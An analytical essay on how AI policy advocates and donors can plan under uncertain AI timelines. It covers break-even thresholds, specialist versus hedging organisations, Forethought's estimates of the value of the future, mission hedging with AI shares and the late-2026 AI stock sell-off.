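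Clark used to be more firmly on the cautious side. In a retrospective on the language model GPT-2, quoted in *gpt2 five years on*, he recommended pushing a couple of ideas that are good in all futures rather than betting confidently on one. He also called policy "a ratchet", because governments rarely give back powers they receive. The list of cautious ideas has grown since then. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reported 23 "low-regret" proposals from the think tank IFP for dealing with AI that automates AI research, the main danger on short timelines. If proposals like these made the no-regret option worth 6 points when AI comes soon, the stronger policy would need p above 64% with c at 4.

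### How much to commit

Most groups can divide their effort between the two policies. Suppose p is 40%, c is 4, and each policy's value grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, so four times the staff achieve twice as much. If the group puts everything into the short-timelines policy, it can expect 1.6 points, compared with 3 from the no-regret policy. But it does best by putting 22% of its effort into the short-timelines policy, for an expected total of 3.4 points, because the first few people working on either policy achieve the most.

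This assumes that a smaller campaign does less damage if it fails, which is reasonable for quiet research or drafting. The assumption is doubtful for a public warning, since a senator who remembers that the warning was wrong won't care how many staff worked on it. If the group loses the full 4 points when a campaign of any size fails, the best it can expect from any campaign is 2.6 points, and it should keep to the no-regret policy.

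Kelly's rule is for sizing financial bets, where an investor who halves her stake also halves her possible loss. Some policy bets damage a group's reputation nearly as much when the group takes a cautious half-measure as when it commits fully. The half-measure can then be the worst choice, because it brings much less of the benefit.

### Which timeline to plan for

The break-even formula needs a value for each outcome as well as a probability, and the values may depend on when AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tries to estimate this. Leverage here means how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be right. The note compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research:

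- **End of 2027.** An American company that already leads the field gets there first, and progress then accelerates quickly. Governments have had little time to prepare.
- **End of 2035.** An American developer is still the most likely leader, but it may be a different company, and China has a real chance. People have had about a decade to get used to AI like today's.
- **End of 2045.** China and the US are about equally likely to lead. Advocates understand the problem better, but they may have less influence over whoever is building the technology.

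A person can improve the future either by making an AI takeover less likely or by making the future better if no takeover happens. Forethought values the first kind of work by multiplying the reduction in takeover risk by how good the future would be without a takeover. So preventing a takeover is worth more if people would go on to use their freedom well.

Two people at Forethought separately estimated how good that future would be, by multiplying the chances of avoiding four other failures. Each cell gives the first person's estimate and then the second's, rounded.

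| If there is no AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people don't seize nearly all power | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| Enough of those with influence have good values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
| They reflect well and reach good compromises | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
| Value of the future (1 is best) | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

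The future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario by one estimate, and 54% more by the other. Forethought summarises this range as 30–50%. Cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

If outcomes in the late case count for that much more in the worked comparison, the threshold rises from 50% to between 56% and 61%. This is because the no-regret policy's benefits and the influence that a failed bet would destroy are both worth more in a better future.

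These figures are very uncertain. Forethought calls the note rough and several of the inputs guesses, and it admits that the same people might have ranked short timelines first on "a different day". The two estimates agree on the order of the three dates, but one is nearly five times the other for 2027, mostly because of a disagreement about people's values. The first person's percentages for 2045 also multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which seems to be an arithmetic slip. The main lesson is still that an advocate who considers only the chance of preventing a disaster, and ignores what would follow, may plan for the wrong timeline.

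The best timeline to plan for also depends on what a person can contribute. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start today may well do the most good by preparing for 2027, when there won't be time to train others. Funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. The effective altruism movement has grown by 10–25% a year, and at that rate its resources would be two to six times larger after eight years. For work on improving a future without a takeover, Forethought tentatively favours 2045.

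Timelines also affect which candidates a donor has reason to back. Forethought notes that supporting people for state or junior national office is more valuable on longer timelines, since they need years to reach more powerful positions. By that reasoning, a donor who expects transformative AI in 2027 has little reason to help someone like Alex Bores win a first term in Congress, except as a signal to legislators already in office.

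Oscar Delaney, an AI policy researcher, collected further reasons to focus on short timelines and on long ones. If timelines are short, fewer people will have had a chance to work on the problem, so each of them matters more, and it is easier to predict how developers will build the technology. If timelines are long, junior staff will have become senior, slow projects such as international agreements will have had time to work, and advocates can wait for a more receptive US administration.

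Two people who agree on when AI is likely to arrive may still have reason to plan for different dates if they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely may believe that most of the danger comes from AI arriving unusually early, and should then prepare for that. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very likely may see a chance of avoiding it only if AI comes late, and should then concentrate on making the most of the extra time.

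Delaney also argues that it is easier to switch from short-term plans to long-term ones than the reverse. One reader concluded that people should do the urgent work now and leave the rest for later. That works for a researcher who can move to another project, but it is less convincing for a group that has made a highly public bet, because damage to its reputation carries over to the next project. Some long-term work can't wait either, since nobody can build a research field or a movement quickly.

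Judging by Ord's estimates in the Forethought essay on broad timelines, people give up on slow projects too easily. He estimates that a book on AI takes about five years to have its full effect and that there is roughly a one in five chance of transformative AI arriving first, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

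### Should each organisation hedge?

In *Powerless Predictions*, Leicht recommends that each policy organisation choose one narrow prediction about AI and build everything around it, including its alliances, staff and brand. An organisation that is unsure which future to expect could instead prepare a little for all of them.

His reason is that AI policy mostly changes in brief periods after a striking event, such as the first major misuse or the first obvious wave of job losses. Politicians then turn to people who already have standing on that subject. An organisation that expects job losses to come first should spend years working with unions and displaced workers, because it will look opportunistic if it turns up only after the layoffs. Organisations that hedge will each have middling credibility on everything, and established unions or defence experts will lead the debate instead.

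Leicht accepts that an organisation may become nearly obsolete if its prediction fails. He expects the field as a whole to be safe because different organisations will choose different predictions. The field's safety depends heavily on their doing so, as a small example shows.

Suppose there are five equally likely futures and five organisations. A specialist that prepares for one future has a 50% chance of shaping the law if that future occurs and no chance otherwise, while a generalist has an 8% chance in any future.

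| How the five organisations divide up | Chance that at least one shapes the law |
|---|---|
| Five generalists | 34% |
| Five specialists, one for each future | 50% |
| Five specialists, four of them on the same future | 29% |

Specialists do better only if they spread out across possible futures, and it is unclear who would make them. Their staff talk to the same forecasters and apply to the same funders, and nobody wants to run the organisation assigned to the least likely future. Leicht hopes that funding and public attention will act like a market and fill the gaps.

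He blames safety campaigners for not foreseeing in 2023 that AI would become a partisan issue and that thresholds based on computing power would become less precise. He thinks they ignored their own forecasts, but they may just be better at predicting what AI can do than how politicians and voters will respond. This raises another doubt, because betting on which policy window opens first requires predicting both.

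The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, takes the hedging approach in a set of recommendations for the EU. CFG's *AI Preparedness* warns governments against staking everything on one outcome and proposes twenty policies meant to work in all five of its scenarios:

- AI progress levels off.
- A few companies dominate.
- The US and China race each other.
- Countries cooperate after a scare.
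- AI systems automate their own improvement.

CFG started with more than forty ideas. Its evaluators rated each one on urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the scenarios, then picked their ten favourites. CFG flagged an idea as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw serious risks in some scenario. The final twenty include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay and funding research on AI safety.

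A policy that suits every future may still be very hard to pass. CFG puts a single European capital market among its most urgent options, but rates it low on political feasibility and high on difficulty. CFG also says that its twenty policies depend on one another and that governments shouldn't pick only the ones they like. The package is itself a large bet, because its value depends on governments carrying out most of it.

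Leicht and CFG are advising different people, so they could both be right. A government has to cope with whichever future arrives, even if it prepared for the wrong one, whereas a small campaign group that bets wrong can close and its staff can find other jobs. An organisation so prominent that its failure would discredit everyone else is a harder case, because its bets put the others at risk too.

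### One political fund or many?

Leicht applies similar reasoning to election money. He wants donors who care about AI safety to build several political funds with different allies and messages, so that a free-market Republican and a left-wing populist could each find one to work with. These funds would have to start early, because people in Washington distrust newcomers with a lot of money and no record.

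He takes seriously the case for a single fund. Its supporters expect Democrats to lead on regulating technology, and think no Democrat can win while opposing unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. On that view, only one coalition is workable, and money spent outside it is wasted. One large fund can also answer an opponent quickly, while five small ones may each wait for the others to pay.

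Leicht replies that supporters of a single fund overestimate what additional spending achieves, because money is most useful for finding a message that makes a politician care about the subject. Most spending after that goes to winning elections, where it achieves much less. Leicht cites the $19 million spent supporting Bores, who still lost, though one race is weak evidence.

Leicht's better argument is that nobody knows which AI safety law would work best, so a movement with a single fund might unite behind one proposal, get it through Congress, and then find that it doesn't make anyone safer. Having several funds would make that mistake less likely. They would also be more likely to disagree in public. Leicht welcomes that, but a busy legislator could use the disagreement as an excuse to do nothing.

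Leicht wants these funds to be uncorrelated, so that a setback for one isn't a setback for all. Different political views would help. But many of the donors he has in mind work at AI companies and hold shares in them, so a fall in AI shares could shrink all the funds at once.

### When money and influence move together

Some donors have a respectable reason to hold shares in the companies they worry about. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2019) presents the first formal model of mission hedging, which means investing so that funds grow when the problem a donor is trying to solve gets worse. For example, a charity fighting climate change could hold oil shares. If oil companies do well, emissions are probably rising, and the charity has more money when it most needs it.

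The same idea can apply to AI. Suppose a charity has $100 million, AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each dollar does twice as much good if progress is fast. An ordinary portfolio grows to $110 million in either case. The same money in AI shares grows to $150 million in a good market and falls to $60 million in a bad one, an average of $105 million. The table therefore counts each dollar spent during fast progress as two.

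| Investment | Money if progress is fast | Money if progress is slow | Average good done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary portfolio | $110 million | $110 million | 165 |
| AI shares that track progress perfectly | $150 million | $60 million | 180 |
| AI shares with a correlation of 0.3 | $118.5 million on average | $91.5 million on average | 164 |

If AI shares track progress perfectly, the charity does more good with them despite their lower average return. But if the correlation is 0.3, the shares are slightly worse than the ordinary portfolio.

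That figure comes from a 2022 analysis, *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, which estimated that a simple portfolio of AI shares would have at most a 0.3 correlation with AI progress. Semiconductor shares correlated with AI test scores only slightly more than the S&P 500 did (0.17 against 0.15). Under most of the assumptions tested, mission hedging did worse than a well-diversified portfolio. The analysis came before the boom in AI shares, when AI was a small part of what companies like Google did, so the correlation may be higher now.

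Even under favourable assumptions, the strategy doesn't suit everyone. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that it was for "specific foundations" fighting a specific problem, and that a university, for instance, might do better to sell its oil shares. In a discussion of *a generalized strategy of mission hedging investing in evil*, one reader noted that there is no divestment movement over AI risk and that technology giants are very large compared with philanthropic investments. A charity that holds their shares therefore gives them little practical help, although critics may still call it a hypocrite.

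Many AI safety donors hold AI shares without having made any such calculation. *most donors get risk wrong*, an essay from August 2026, points out that some people insist on rigorous evidence before they give but keep their wealth in a single AI company. Semiconductor and AI hardware shares had lost more than $1 trillion in July. Selling some shares would reduce these donors' risk without changing what they fund.

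A group that depends on such donors has a further problem if its influence also depends on the AI boom. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI shares crash and a 20% chance that politicians stop believing the group's forecasts. If the two events are independent, there is a 4% chance that both happen. If the crash is what makes politicians stop believing, that chance rises to 20%, and the group loses its money just when it needs to rebuild its reputation.

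If a donor supports AI regulation and owns shares in AI companies, her political and financial outcomes may offset each other. If a strict law passes, her shares may fall, but she needs the money less. If no law passes and AI companies do well, she has more to spend on trying again to pass one.

### Did the share falls of 2026 discredit advocates?

After GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, Leicht argued in *Bubble Politics* that a crash would discredit people working on AI policy, even if AI kept improving. They had built their credibility on AI being bigger than most people expected, so politicians who saw share prices collapse might decide they had been wrong all along. He advised those who had made the boldest claims to go quiet until the conversation picked up again, because explaining what they had really meant would only remind people of the contrast between their claims and what had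 happened.

Large falls came about a year later. By October 30, 2026, *Stock Market Bloodbath Spikes Fears of AI Bubble Bursting* (Wilkins, 2026) was reporting heavy losses in major AI shares. In the days after the November elections, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction (a fall of at least 10% from its peak), according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Nasdaq then lost 10% in one week, its worst since 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026).

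On November 25 the Nasdaq 100 fell again, by more than 4%, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). By December 1 the S&P 500 was also in a correction and had lost its gains for the year (Faridi, 2026, *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction*).

Leicht predicted four consequences of a crash. The table sets them against the record up to early December.

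| Predicted consequence | What happened |
|---|---|
| Experts who said AI would be transformative lose credibility | No clear sign of it |
| Policies that favour AI investment lose support | Voters rejected data centres, but before the worst falls |
| Laws against catastrophic risk become harder to pass | Not tested, since Congress was already stalled |
| Populist attacks on AI become more attractive | Already strong before the worst falls |

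Stanciuc links the early November falls in share prices to voters having backed limits on data centres, so in that case politics moved the market. Someone who looked only at the end of the year would see falling shares and a public backlash, and might wrongly conclude that the falls had caused the backlash.

Commentators mostly kept the value of AI companies separate from the importance of AI. Croucher blamed the way companies had financed AI, citing high interest rates, heavy borrowing and turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia. Yet Nvidia had just reported that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled. In *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation published by Krugman (2026), the economist Jared Bernstein said AI was probably a bubble but might also transform productivity.

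Political attention to AI risk also continued while prices fell. More than 1,000 people signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe, which makes sense only if they still thought its technology was powerful. At the end of November, Amodei ignored Leicht's advice to keep quiet, announced Anthropic's training delay and called for more regulation. OpenAI echoed the call.

The attack that followed was close to the opposite of the one Leicht expected. In December the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in The New York Times that AI companies profit from panics about AI. *The ‘AI Fear Arbitrage’, and Who Profits from the Panic* (Parekh, 2026) describes the day behind her essay, when a rumour spread that unreleased AI research had broken RSA, a widely used form of encryption. Before the research appeared that evening, Amodei made his call for regulation and Anthropic's shares jumped. Parekh sets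 out both sides and leans against Tufekci's charge. Still, people have a reason to doubt a speaker whose shares rise when he warns them, much as the official in Morris's model has a reason to doubt an adviser he suspects of bias.

The 2026 falls in AI share prices therefore count against the view that any crash will discredit advocates. They are weaker evidence about the crash Leicht probably had in mind. He was writing when many people thought AI progress had stalled, and a politician could easily have taken falling prices as confirmation of that, whereas in late 2026 AI was plainly still improving fast. Two months is also a short time, no poll measured whether politicians trusted advocates less, and prices could fall much further.

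In the same weeks, AI shares fell even though AI progress was fast. This is a difficulty for mission hedging, because a donor who held the shares to have more money during rapid progress ended up with less.

### Making a failed bet cost less

An advocate has little control over when AI arrives, but she can reduce c, and the easiest first step is to state probabilities. In the earlier example of an adviser and a legislator, the adviser lost 41 points of trust after a failed 90% forecast and 5 after a failed 20% forecast. If c consisted entirely of lost trust, the same proportional reduction would cut it from 4 to about 0.5 and lower the threshold in the worked comparison from 50% to 33%. Strategic costs, such as provoking an industry to organise, would remain.

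A range of dates is also safer than a single year, and harder to turn into a headline. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker summing this up as "no idea when it will happen", which he thinks is closer to the truth than "four years".

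A group can wait for evidence without delaying indefinitely if it ties action to an observable trigger. In the earlier case where p is 40% and c is 4, the short-timelines policy alone is worth 1.6 points and the no-regret policy 3. Suppose the group starts with the no-regret policy and switches only if an independent tester reports that AI can complete a month-long research project unaided. If the chance of such a report is 80% when AI comes soon and 20% when it comes late, a report raises p to 73%. Even if the late start cuts the benefit of the short-timelines policy from 10 points to 7, the whole plan is worth about 3.4 points, more than either policy alone.

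The trigger has to be clear enough that people can tell whether it has been met. Anthropic's thresholds failed partly because the company couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed them. MacAskill and Moll's wager is a better guide because it specifies which agency publishes the figure and what to do if the result is close. A campaign group could do the same, and could also have an outsider decide whether the event has happened.

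Review dates are useful when the expected event doesn't come, as in 1976, when no pandemic followed the swine flu warning. A campaign group could commit at the start to a board review every January and write down which findings would lead it to stop. CFG promises something similar for its twenty policies, which it calls a "living document".

An organisation can also review its bets too often. Elmore complains that people abandon projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which turn out worse. An organisation following Leicht's advice needs several years to earn its allies' trust, so it can't change its prediction whenever a new model comes out. A fixed review date helps protect it from overreacting to a bad week in the stock market or never reacting.

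The hardest part is separating the bettor's reputation from everyone else's. In 2025 Clark wanted to be more forthright about his timelines "as an individual", but few listeners will treat a co-founder's forecasts as unrelated to Anthropic. A new organisation with its own name, staff and donors has a better chance of keeping its failure from damaging others' reputations, at least among people who follow the subject closely enough to tell the groups apart. Colleagues who disagree with a bold forecast can help by saying so when it comes out, because disagreeing only after the forecast fails looks like an excuse.
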